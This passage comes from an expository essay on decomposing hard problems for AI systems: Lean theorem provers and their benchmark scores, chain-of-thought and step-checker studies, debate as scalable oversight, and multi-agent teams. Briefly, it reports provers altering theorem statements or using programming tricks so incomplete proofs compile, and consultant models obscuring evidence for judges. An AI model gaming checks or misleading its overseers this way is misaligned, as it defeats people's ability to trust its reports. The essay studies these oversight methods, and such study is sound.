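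Proving that fewer tiles can't work takes a separate idea. Gemini 3 Pro found one when the researchers asked it which mathematical tools might help. It looked for squares that each need their own tile, because any rectangle containing two of them would also contain an uncovered square. To find enough of these squares, it used a theorem of Erdős and Szekeres. If the longest rising subsequence of a list of n different numbers has length a, and the longest falling one has length b, then ab is at least n, so a + b is at least 2√n. In a computer test, the model's rule for choosing the squares succeeded on 98 of 100 random 10 × 10 arrangements. The test alone doesn't prove the lower bound, which has to hold for every arrangement.

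A complete formal proof exists, announced in February 2026 by lean-tom (2026), a user of the Lean community's online chat. It is about 4,700 lines long and also uses the theorem of Erdős and Szekeres.

Several months later, *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten single models on the problem. None solved it, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, although solutions had been online for almost a year. *ComBench* contains 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, and GPT-5.5 had the best overall score, 65.4 per cent. Half of the problems require a concrete object, such as a tiling or a colouring, as well as a proof, and a program checks the object. Kimi-K2.6 was considerably weaker than GPT-5.5 on the problems that require only a proof, but outperformed it on those that also require an object when each model's best of four attempts counted. Problems about whether some object exists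 and how to build it were consistently among the hardest for the leading models.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues, who produced the human-guided solution to Problem 6, have since built a system in which a model provides the guidance. Their paper, *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026), reports the best scores to date on eight sets of competition problems, including the 2025 IMO. The system got perfect scores on AIME 2025 and 2026, and 93.75 per cent on MathArena's 12 previously unsolved problems, compared with 80.21 per cent for GPT-5.5.

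The system has three roles. A Reasoner explores small cases, writes a plan of typically six to ten steps and carries it out. A Verifier checks whether each step is logically sound and, separately, whether it achieves its goal in the plan. Neither check shows whether that goal was worth pursuing, so a Meta-Strategist decides that. It keeps a record of every failed plan, and it can forbid the Reasoner to try the same direction again or stop it from running more code when the search is not making progress.

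This is very different from a tree of workers who each see one self-contained piece. The Meta-Strategist works in a single session throughout, and its memory of the failures provides a rough signal about what helps, which the Verifier's checks don't provide. Systems that prove theorems through lemmas also need some way to decide which lemmas are worth proving.

The failures on Problem 6 probably don't show what the best current models can do. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem of the 2026 IMO in tests by AutoFyn's makers. Those tests didn't require dividing the problems among workers who couldn't see them whole, so it is less clear whether a team of such bounded workers could have done the same.

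## Splitting hard theorems into lemmas

The best evidence that bounded workers can solve hard problems in pieces comes from systems that write proofs for a proof assistant such as Lean. In many of these systems, one model sees the whole theorem and divides it into lemmas, intermediate statements that other workers prove separately. Those workers may see only their own lemma, unlike the solvers in the word-problem experiments and the relays. Several systems have now reportedly proved every problem in a large collection from the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It is harder to establish how much of that success comes from splitting theorems into lemmas.

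### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. The user states a theorem with every variable and assumption explicit, then writes a proof as a series of commands. A small core program checks that each inference follows from the rules of logic and from results Lean has already accepted. Many of those results come from Mathlib, a large shared library of theorems.

A lemma stated in Lean is close to an ideal subtask. Its statement contains all the assumptions a worker may use, so the worker doesn't need to know what the lemma is for. The worker can also be unreliable, because Lean checks the proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025), which describes a system built around lemmas, adds that lemmas from different attempts can be combined freely and that the list of proved lemmas shows progress.

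Lean also checks how the pieces fit together. Squaring √(x + 3) = x − 3 gives a quadratic with the false root 1, but a checker who saw only the quadratic could not know that the root was false. In Lean, an argument that claimed 1 as a solution to the original equation would fail to compile because that claim has no valid proof.

A Lean user can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which Lean temporarily accepts as a proof of any statement. Lean can therefore confirm that a theorem follows from five lemmas before anyone has proved any of them.

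### An outline with gaps

*Hilbert* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits theorems recursively. A general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the best version, plans the proof, and a smaller prover model trained to write Lean does most of the detailed work.

One of their examples, from a 2002 American high-school competition, is to prove that if n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number, then n is 42. Hilbert's outline, in simplified notation and without a trivial fourth gap, looks like this.

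```
Given: n > 0, and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is a whole number
  A.  The sum equals (41n + 42) / (42n)               sorry
  B.  42n divides 41n + 42                            sorry
  C.  For every k, if 41n + 42 = k(42n), then k = 1   sorry
Therefore n = 42 (from B and C)
```

The worker who proves C needs to know only that n is positive, and the proof doesn't involve fractions. If k were 0, then 41n + 42 would be 0, which is impossible. If k were 2 or more, 41n + 42 would be at least 84n, so 43n would be at most 42, which is also impossible.

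Hilbert goes through the following steps.

1. The prover attempts the whole theorem four times.
2. If every attempt fails, the planner searches Mathlib for useful results, writes a full proof in ordinary language and turns it into an outline with gaps. Lean checks the outline, and the planner repairs any errors.
3. The planner rewrites each gap as a separate theorem, with the earlier results it needs. Lean checks that these theorems together imply the original one.
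4. The prover attempts each lemma four times. If it fails, the planner judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated, and revises the outline if not.
5. If the lemma seems sound, the planner tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's error messages. It stops when a failed proof runs past 30 lines, which suggests that the lemma needs further splitting.
6. The system splits any remaining lemma in the same way, down to five levels. It then joins all the proofs, and Lean checks the result.

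A much larger prover from DeepSeek had failed on the problem about 42 in more than 8,000 attempts, while Hilbert proved it with only one level of splitting. But a good student could solve the problem in a minute or two. The difficulty was mostly in writing the argument in Lean, where Hilbert's proof of B takes dozens of lines.

The second step also limits what success shows about insight. Before Hilbert splits a theorem, a model that sees the whole problem has already written a full proof, though not necessarily a correct one. If the theorem needs a key idea, that model has to find it. *MechMath* (2026) tested a different prover on four Putnam problems and found that it couldn't complete one of them without an informal proof to follow.

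### From 7 per cent to every problem

PutnamBench is a collection of Putnam problems stated in Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs for 49 of the 658 problems then in the collection. The final model writes a whole proof at once, and the team used splitting mainly to produce training data. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, wrote proof outlines with gaps, and a prover with 7 billion parameters filled them. The team then collected hundreds of theorems that the small prover couldn't prove whole but could prove lemma by lemma.

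Those hundreds of theorems are direct evidence that splitting can help a worker prove theorems it otherwise couldn't. However, they are a selected set, and a far larger model wrote the outlines.

During training, the final model often wrote proofs that did not use the lemmas in its own plan. Ren and colleagues penalised this and report that accuracy improved, especially on complex theorems. But Liang and colleagues had found that, on problems with numerical answers, rewarding a model for addressing every subproblem lowered its accuracy. One possible reason for the difference is that a lemma in Lean has to be proved, while a model can fill a labelled section of ordinary text with anything.

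Some successful provers do not plan their lemmas in advance. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof builds a proof line by line, searching a tree of possible next commands. It reached a silver-medal score at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 56 per cent on PutnamBench, according to *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026). Aristotle, which proved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, combines this kind of search with informal reasoning. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a system that submits its work to Lean one lemma at a time, as a compromise between checking every command and checking only complete proofs.

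The scores below come from slightly different versions of PutnamBench, and the systems' budgets differ enormously.

| System | Problems proved (%) | Reported compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.4 | 1,024 attempts per problem |
| Seed-Prover | 50.4 | – |
| Hilbert, one run per problem | 55.9 | 24.4 million tokens per solved problem, on average |
| AlphaProof | 56 | – |
| Hilbert, repeated runs | 70.0 | not tracked |
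| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9 | 10 days of one H20 processor per problem |

By September 2026 the collection had grown to 672 problems, and *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems on its leaderboard with reported proofs of all of them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, and that Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11. One perfect score on that contest cost about $50 per problem.

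The same paper reports that Aristotle and AxiomProver have formalised solutions to open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that AxiomProver solved a research conjecture about numerical semigroups. These problems are not routine, but success on them doesn't show that splitting theorems into lemmas was responsible, since the systems also use strong models, long searches and constant feedback from Lean.

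### Taking the split away

Varambally and colleagues varied the depth of splitting on miniF2F, whose test set contains 244 high-school competition problems. The table also includes the score they report for the prover alone with many more attempts.

| Set-up | Problems proved (%) |
|---|---|
| Prover alone, 4 attempts | 74.6 |
| Prover alone, 8,192 attempts | 92.2 |
| Hilbert, up to 2 levels of splitting | 98.4 |
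| Hilbert, up to 3 levels | 98.7 |
| Hilbert, up to 5 levels | 99.2 |

Hilbert scores almost 25 points higher than four attempts by the prover alone, but repeated attempts without splitting account for nearly 18 of those points. The remaining seven points equal about 17 problems. Nearly all the benefit of depth comes from the first two levels, and going from two to five adds only two problems.

More attempts alone don't explain Hilbert's advantage. On problems it had to split, it made about 940 calls on average, far fewer than 8,192. But more than half of those calls went to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote some of the proofs. When Varambally and colleagues stopped Gemini from writing proofs, Hilbert needed more levels of splitting to reach similar scores.

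Changing the planner made a much larger difference. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as planner, Hilbert proved 13.3 per cent of PutnamBench, about the same as its prover had managed without splitting. The procedure was unchanged, so it evidently helps little without a planner that can find good splits. In 87 per cent of the failures with gpt-oss-120b, the planner never produced a usable outline. With Gemini as planner, failures came later in the process, and 45 per cent of them occurred while the system was trying to prove the lemmas.

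Repairing failed proofs also accounts for much of the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone proved 49.1 per cent of miniF2F in 16,384 attempts. With the same model and number of calls, a system called Delta Prover reached 95.9 per cent, but it combined splitting with repeated repair. *Solving Formal Math Problems by Decomposition and Iterative Reflection* (2025), which introduces Delta Prover, tests the contribution of splitting on a single olympiad problem. Solving it by splitting it into 83 subproblems took fewer calls than repair alone. The result is encouraging, but one problem can't show how often splitting helps.

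Requena and colleagues built a deliberately simple prover with no recursive splitting. A model writes a proof, receives Lean's errors, updates a short set of notes and tries again, up to 50 times. On a sample of 100 Putnam problems, the feedback helped most, followed by the notes and then by tools for searching Mathlib and the web. The full system proved 54.7 per cent of PutnamBench, almost the same as one run of Hilbert.

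It also used far fewer tokens, though how many fewer is unclear. Requena and colleagues report 4.2 million tokens per problem for their system and 1,880 million for Hilbert. Hilbert's developers report an average of 24.4 million for the problems it solved, so the 1,880 million figure presumably includes long, unsuccessful searches.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The simple prover used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and could search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. It could also leave gaps in a proof and fill them on a later attempt, so it may well have split problems informally, but with a single worker that had the whole theorem available throughout.

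*LEVER* (2026) comes closest to comparing a divided team with a solo baseline. Its system works on each subgoal in a separate context, while the baseline keeps the entire proof and every message from Lean in one conversation. Both could spend up to $3 per problem. The divided system proved more problems at almost every budget from 25 cents up, and it read fewer than half as many tokens.

Isolated workers can use fewer tokens than one long conversation. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads the whole conversation every time, it reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million tokens over 100 turns. Ten separate conversations of ten turns each require only 550,000. Splitting the work also uses tokens, but the total is still lower if the split uses fewer than 4.5 million.

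*LEVER* also gives the system that splits theorems a model that predicts how much each subgoal will cost to prove, so the savings come partly from choosing good splits. Its baseline is an agent called NearAI, and an entry named NEAR AI has a full score on PutnamBench. If they are the same kind of agent, a perfect score doesn't require explicit splitting, and the main benefit of splitting on these problems is now lower cost.

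### Lemmas that don't help

A split can fail in several ways, even when Lean checks every proof. For the problem about 42, a planner might propose that n is less than 42, which is false. It might propose that n is even, which is true but doesn't determine n. Or it might propose that n is 42 under the original assumptions, which restates the problem without making it any easier.

A false lemma can't get into a finished proof, but workers can waste a lot of effort on it. A prover can limit the waste by looking for counterexamples. *Aristotle* reports that the system found four false exercises in a few chapters of Terence Tao's Lean-based analysis textbook and gave an explicit counterexample to each.

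*Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) indicates how often splits fail, though its theorems concern the correctness of computer programs. The system discarded 32 to 46 per cent of its runs because at least one proposed lemma failed a quick automatic test on sample inputs. Such a test would refute the claim that n is less than 42 only if it tried n = 42, the only value that meets the lemma's assumptions. The system also failed to derive the goal from the proposed lemmas in 45 to 59 per cent of individual rounds of splitting.

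Recording failures also saves work. In another program verification experiment, reported in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026), the system returned to an earlier point 52 times and recorded the reason each time so that later plans would avoid the same failed approaches.

A system can avoid proving useless lemmas by starting with the main theorem. In *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system first proves the theorem assuming all the lemmas, then proves only the lemmas that this proof used. If the theorem doesn't follow from them, the system can discard the split without having proved any lemmas. *ProofCompass* (2025) screens lemmas earlier, by instructing a model not to select any that merely restate the theorem's assumptions or conclusion.

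A lemma that is nearly as hard as the theorem is more difficult to recognise. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) uses a simplified model of proof search to explain why such a lemma is inefficient. A proof of six steps with ten options at each is like the six-dial lock, and searching for it whole may take a million trials. Two lemmas of three steps each take 10³ + 10³ = 2,000 trials, but one lemma of five steps and another of one take 10⁵ + 10 = 100,010, about 50 times as many. The calculation leaves out the work of finding the lemmas, which may be most of the problem.

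The system in *LEVER* rejects a split if it predicts that proving all the lemmas will take more work than proving the original theorem. On one problem from the 1972 Putnam, it rejected its first split before working on any of the lemmas, then proved the theorem using a second split.

Rögnvaldsson and colleagues instead decide when to abandon a split after attempts have failed. Their program estimates the probability q that another attempt will succeed and its cost c, and continues only while q − λc is positive, where λ is the weight the user gives to cost. The estimate of q depends partly on whether earlier attempts produced similar proofs or repeated the same errors. On 85 Putnam problems, this rule cut the cost by 28.9 per cent on average compared with making a fixed number of attempts, with no loss of accuracy.

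### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but the statement may not mean what its author intended. Division often causes this problem because Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so 1/2, 1/3 and 1/7 are all 0. If somebody wrote the problem about 42 in natural numbers, the sum would be a whole number for every positive n, and the claim that n must be 42 would be false. Hilbert's version avoids this by declaring the fractions to be rational numbers, and Hilbert's prompts repeatedly warn the planner about the same mistake in lemmas.

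A mistranslated lemma may waste time, but it can't make the final result wrong, because Lean checks that the lemmas as written imply the theorem as written. Mistranslating the main theorem is much more serious. The system might use up its whole budget on a false statement, or quickly prove one that is true for an uninteresting reason. For example, if the statement assumes that a natural number is less than 0, anything follows.

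A supervisor therefore has to read the main statement and the definitions it uses, but can rely on Lean to check the lemmas. Requena and colleagues add a model that checks whether the prover has altered the theorem or used a programming trick to make an incomplete proof compile. This check is useful, but unlike Lean's, it depends on a model's judgement.

Formal statements can also make a problem easier by including the answer. The theorem about 42 includes the value of n, which a contestant has to find. In the tiling problem from the 2025 olympiad, knowing that the answer is 2,112 would immediately rule out the obvious diagonal arrangement. Some of the full scores on PutnamBench are for versions that include the answers.

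Scores also depend on the choice of problems. When Ren and colleagues selected 15 recent AIME problems to state in Lean, they left out geometry, combinatorics and counting, which can be awkward to formalise. On a separate set of combinatorics problems, their model was given the answers and proved only 12 of the 77 it attempted. High scores in algebra and number theory may therefore be a poor guide to performance on problems where the main difficulty is finding a construction.

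### One long attempt in ordinary language

Models can also write complete olympiad proofs without Lean or separate lemma provers, as OpenAI's model did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and GPT-5.5 did on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Such a model may well use lemmas in its reasoning, but it chooses and proves them with access to the whole problem.

Varambally and colleagues report that general-purpose models could solve about 83 per cent of PutnamBench problems in ordinary language, as judged by human graders, when the best public provers managed only 13 per cent in Lean. Hilbert raised the Lean score to 70 per cent, still below the score in ordinary language. Splitting theorems into lemmas therefore probably did more to turn proofs that models could already find into valid Lean than to solve problems they couldn't solve whole.

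That translation is still valuable to a supervisor, who would otherwise have to find errors in pages of plausible argument. But it doesn't always produce an argument that people can easily follow. Hilbert's Putnam proofs average 1,454 lines, and the longest has more than 15,000. In *Positivity and negativity for h-bases for n* (2026), a number theory paper, Aristotle found the first proofs of several results and verified them in Lean. One of the mathematicians then studied its arguments, questioned the system about its reasoning and wrote new proofs for publication.

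## Whether results on mathematics carry over to other tasks

A result on mathematics predicts results on another task only if that task shares the features that made the mathematics test work, four of which matter most.

1. Subtasks have clear boundaries, so a worker can finish one without knowing much about the others.
2. Competent people agree on what counts as a right step.
3. A wrong step usually spoils the final answer, so a right answer is evidence of right steps.
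4. Somebody already knows the right answer when the experiment starts.

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend a bakery money to open a second shop, and it asks one worker to estimate the rent, another the sales and a third the wages. A busier street brings more customers but has higher rent, and longer opening hours sell more bread but require another baker. If the sales estimate assumes a shop on the high street that opens at six, while the rent estimate assumes a side street and the wage estimate assumes a start at nine, each estimate can be reasonable even though the combined plan is impossible.

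People will also disagree about the steps. The plan may assume that 2 per cent of passers-by will buy something. Two experienced lenders can disagree about that figure, and neither can prove the other wrong the way anyone can refute 36 ÷ 2 = 17.

Most wrong steps would leave the verdict unchanged, so grading the verdict would show little about whether the steps are right. If the plan forecasts a yearly profit of $60,000 before loan repayments of $25,000, the forecast could be almost $35,000 too high and the shop could still repay the loan. Uesato and colleagues warn about fields where bad behaviour improves the measured outcome. Their warning applies to business plans, since a more flattering forecast makes the loan more likely.

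Finally, the bank has to wait years to learn whether the bakery repays the loan, and even then the shop may have failed because of roadworks that nobody could have predicted. If the bank refuses the loan, it never finds out. Some parts of the plan resemble mathematics, such as the repayment schedule, which one worker can check alone in a few minutes. But if the bank makes a bad decision, an error in the schedule is unlikely to be the cause.

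### Where writing out the steps helps

The broadest evidence on how mathematics differs from other tasks comes from research on chain-of-thought prompting. It bears only indirectly on decomposition, because a single model writes all the steps and has the whole problem in its input. Still, if writing out steps doesn't help with a task, dividing the same steps among several workers probably won't improve accuracy either, unless the workers can gather new information.

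*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) surveys 4,642 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Of these, 110 compared chain-of-thought prompting with asking for the answer directly, making 1,218 comparisons in all. Writing out steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1 to 56.8. Even that small gain might disappear if both methods used the same amount of computation, since a chain of thought uses more.

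Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, produced similar results. Gains were as large as 66.9 per cent on GSM8K and 41.6 per cent on MATH. On 13 datasets that tested knowledge, common sense and informal reasoning, 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant gain, and 26 of those were on two versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. As much as 95 per cent of the gain on MMLU came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output.

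Some of the exceptions don't involve equals signs. Ten models improved significantly on StrategyQA, which contains questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and six improved on MuSR, a set of stories that includes murder mysteries. The questions in both sets are designed to require several steps. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because there was no overall gain on MuSiQue, a third set of multi-step questions.

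Sprague and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from planning a solution or from carrying it out. They had models write a short program as the plan for a GSM8K problem. The models then answered directly, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a computer to run. Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many of the datasets. Working through the program helped much more, and running it on a computer usually helped most.

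This finding and Zhou and colleagues' claim that bad splits caused most of the failures on GSM8K could both be right, because the claim was about problems that remained unsolved after the model had written out its steps. Even if they conflict, much of what step-by-step work adds on school mathematics is reliable calculation, which is a small part of judging a business plan.

Most of the study's datasets have multiple-choice or short answers, and it leaves out long-horizon planning. Its models also date from 2024 or earlier, before developers trained models to reason at length. *Think or Not?* (2025) tested a newer reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, on some of the same kinds of task. The table shows how many points each model gained from longer reasoning.

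| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, with chain of thought | DeepSeek-R1-32B, with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 1.7 | 13.1 |
| MuSR (stories) | 2.1 | 6.1 |
| ProntoQA (formal logic) | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | −0.6 | 2.9 |

In *Think or Not?*, the reasoning model gained something on every test, including the two that involve little formal work. The largest gain, on MMLU-Pro, is hard to interpret because that test includes mathematics, physics and engineering. Both models also wrote about 200 tokens per question on it in the shorter condition, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning.

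Thinking improves accuracy on factual questions much more for some models than for others. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that it raised GPT-5's accuracy on the question set FRAMES from 14.6 to 64.9 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's only from 50.4 to 52.8. Without thinking, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to only 10.4 per cent of the questions, so it apparently declined to answer about three quarters of them. Much of its gain may therefore come from attempting more questions.

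Results on social and emotional judgement are mixed as well. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same series on questions about what people believe and intend. The reasoning models did better on one test, worse in every pairing on another, and worse in most of the comparisons on a third. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), thinking lowered scores in 14 per cent of cases on recognising complex emotions and in 36 to 57 per cent on simpler sentiment tasks.

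Formal tasks don't always benefit either. *SyntaxBench* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognising palindromes with thinking turned on. Reasoning models have extended the benefit of written steps to some tasks outside mathematics, but a gain on mathematics is still a poor predictor of the gain on other tasks.

### Checking steps outside mathematics

Lightman and colleagues' process reward model helped on chemistry and physics exams as well as on calculus, but those subjects use a lot of mathematics. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested step checkers across 14 subjects. For each question, it compared a plain vote among 16 solutions with a vote weighted by the checker's scores. The results below, in per cent, are for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM, a checker trained on mathematics.

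| Subject | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 67.20 | 4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 61.47 | 2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 60.67 | 2.00 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | 62.27 | 0.67 |
| Law | 35.93 | 36.28 | 0.35 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | 45.17 | 0.34 |
| History | 49.20 | 49.40 | 0.20 |

Each subject has about 150 questions, so the gains in law, philosophy and history amount to half a question or less. Someone who had tested this checker only on mathematics, or even on all three sciences, would have expected much larger gains.

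Part of the problem was a lack of training outside mathematics. Zeng and colleagues trained a checker on solutions from all 14 subjects and report a gain of 7.9 per cent over the plain vote in law, compared with 1.3 per cent for the mathematical checker. Step checking can therefore work in law, at least on multiple-choice questions.

However, the language model that wrote the training labels was given the correct answer to each problem, along with definitions of good and bad steps. In a small check by hand, the researchers agreed with 83 per cent of its verdicts on solutions it had called sound and 70 per cent on those it had called flawed. When they removed both the answer and the definitions, agreement on the same solutions fell to 7 and 62 per cent respectively. They didn't remove the two separately, so it is unclear which mattered more. A bank could write definitions for its own workers,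 but it has no answer key for a new business plan.

In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether process reward models, which check each step, still outperform outcome reward models, which judge whole solutions, when the subject changes. Process reward models had their usual advantage on mathematics, but it disappeared across the 14 subjects tested. The most reliable checker was an outcome reward model that wrote out its reasons before giving a single verdict.

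They suggest two main causes. The step labels outside mathematics came from a language model and contained many errors. The solutions also tended to be longer, which gives a step checker more chances to reject a sound one. False rejections do little harm when a worker can redo the rejected step, but here each one counts against the whole solution. Some solutions also contained a mistake that the solver later corrected, and a checker that stops at the first mistake misses the correction.

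False rejections were very common in another experiment on these subjects. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports that a small checker trained on full step labels accepted only 36.4 per cent of the error-free solutions. Its F1 score was 49.45, while a version trained only on final-answer grades scored 46.01, so the step labels added little. The same model, Qwen3-4B, scored 83 on ProcessBench after Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained it on human labels for mathematics. The training and label quality also differed, so the change of subject can't explain the whole gap.

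A checker trained on one formal subject may not work well even on another. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic symbolic examples raised a model's F1 on the mathematics in ProcessBench from 4.1 to only 19.2.

All these experiments used questions with known answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that medicine, finance and science can't rely on the fast feedback available in mathematics. It concludes that feedback in these fields often has to come mainly from checking steps against field-specific criteria, such as clinical guidelines. But step scores can mislead without outcomes to correct them. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step scores may reward fluent but wrong solutions, and its remedy requires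 knowing which solutions were right.

Human workers have trouble as well. A later experiment by Ought comes about as close as any to testing bounded workers on an informal task. People judged short arguments about film reviews, each seeing one step of an argument without the review or the other steps. Together, they could identify some of the invalid arguments by finding implausible steps. The difficulty was that they disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

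### Whether the judge lacks information or skill

Debate is another proposed method for supervising capable models. Two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. It resembles decomposition because the debaters can direct the judge to the step they disagree about. A common baseline for debate is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions that model.

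*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Language models played every role, including the judge. In some tasks, only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. In others, including a two-option version of GSM8K, everyone had the same information, and a weaker judge lacked only skill.

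When the judge lacked information, debate made all but the weakest judge more accurate than they were when answering alone. When the judge lacked only skill, the results were mixed. Debate made GPT-3.5 more accurate, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 and made the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, less accurate. It also made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate, but that model was judging debates between copies of itself. An experimenter who had tested debate only on mathematics might have abandoned a method that worked fairly well on reading tasks.

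Even on the reading tasks, giving the judge the article worked better than debate. Giving a bank all the relevant information would often be impractical, since the applicant knows things about the bakery that the plan leaves out. The bank's position is closer to consultancy. Debate did better than consultancy on every kind of task, though Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy was easy to beat because they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in an earlier experiment with human judges, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

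Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. The judge was about equally likely to believe the consultant whether it was right or wrong. In debates, the judge was much better at noticing when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but somewhat worse at accepting a right one. The researchers consider the results weakly promising for debate. However, they only prompted the models to debate, and training the models to debate or using human judges might change the results.

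### Teams and the structure of the task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on which tasks benefit from being divided. It compares single agents with four kinds of team on six practical tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An agent is a language model that can use tools and react to the results. In some teams the agents worked separately, in some they consulted each other, and in others a coordinator assigned the work. The table shows success rates and relative changes, in per cent.

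| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | +80.8 | +57 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 | +9.2 | −35 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 | +5.6 | −11 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | +1.7 | −19.2 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 | −2.1 | −14.9 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 | −39.1 | −70.0 |

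The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3 per cent, which is no use for predicting the result on either financial analysis or Minecraft. Kim and colleagues gave these two tasks nearly the same complexity score, so complexity doesn't explain the difference in their results. They attribute it to how far the work in each task consists of separate parts.

In financial analysis, one agent could look for news about regulation, another read company filings and a third assess operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting it into a wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent did anything useful.

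In the bakery word problem, as in the Minecraft task, each step needs the result of the one before. Results on mathematics can therefore understate the benefits of dividing work that consists mainly of gathering separate facts. Research for a business plan includes a lot of such work, and three people can investigate rents, wages and competitors at the same time. Success at this research wouldn't show that a team could judge whether the resulting plan is sound, which is a different kind of work.

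Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Current models succeed far more often than that on school mathematics, so a test using it would usually favour the single agent. The study's statistical model, which includes this effect, correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of held-out cases but explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in scores.

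There are two other reasons for caution. The software and command-line tests used only 20 problems each, and the researchers report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance, even with equal limits on the total number of turns. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills came close to a team's performance while using far fewer tokens.

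### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

John Wentworth, who criticised problem factoring after the relay experiment, has said he is much more optimistic about it for mathematics than for anything that touches the real world. He accepts that some practical problems factor well, as in a production line or a competitive market. A baker can buy flour without knowing how to grow wheat, because the grade and price convey nearly everything the baker needs.

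His objection is that supervising AI through decomposition requires people to split almost any problem that comes up, including all the subproblems, and a single problem they can't split may ruin the result. Success on a set of mathematics problems does little to answer this, since the problem-setter has already excluded most of the ways a real task can be awkward.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a related distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A task is crisp if it has a clear measure of performance, and fuzzy if judging the result takes taste. Mathematics problems with an answer key are at the crisp extreme. Leike wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research is "not very crisp".

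In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike reports that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. This would fit Sprague and colleagues' results. It may also be partly a selection effect, because people can label a task reliably when they agree about it quickly, which they tend to do when the task requires little reasoning. If so, decomposition helps least on the fuzzy tasks that are easiest to test.

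Leike is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He argues that researchers have already found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and could write and refine scoring rules for others. A reader commenting under his post objects that crisp work also involves fuzzy judgements throughout. For example, someone who writes code for an experiment also decides which results to plot and which patterns to mention. If the reader is right, a supervisor can't put all the fuzzy judgements into one subtask and check that one carefully.

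Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They consider fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, so people's approval doesn't show that an answer is right. According to the accompanying post, splitting such a task into easier pieces may not be enough, because existing methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

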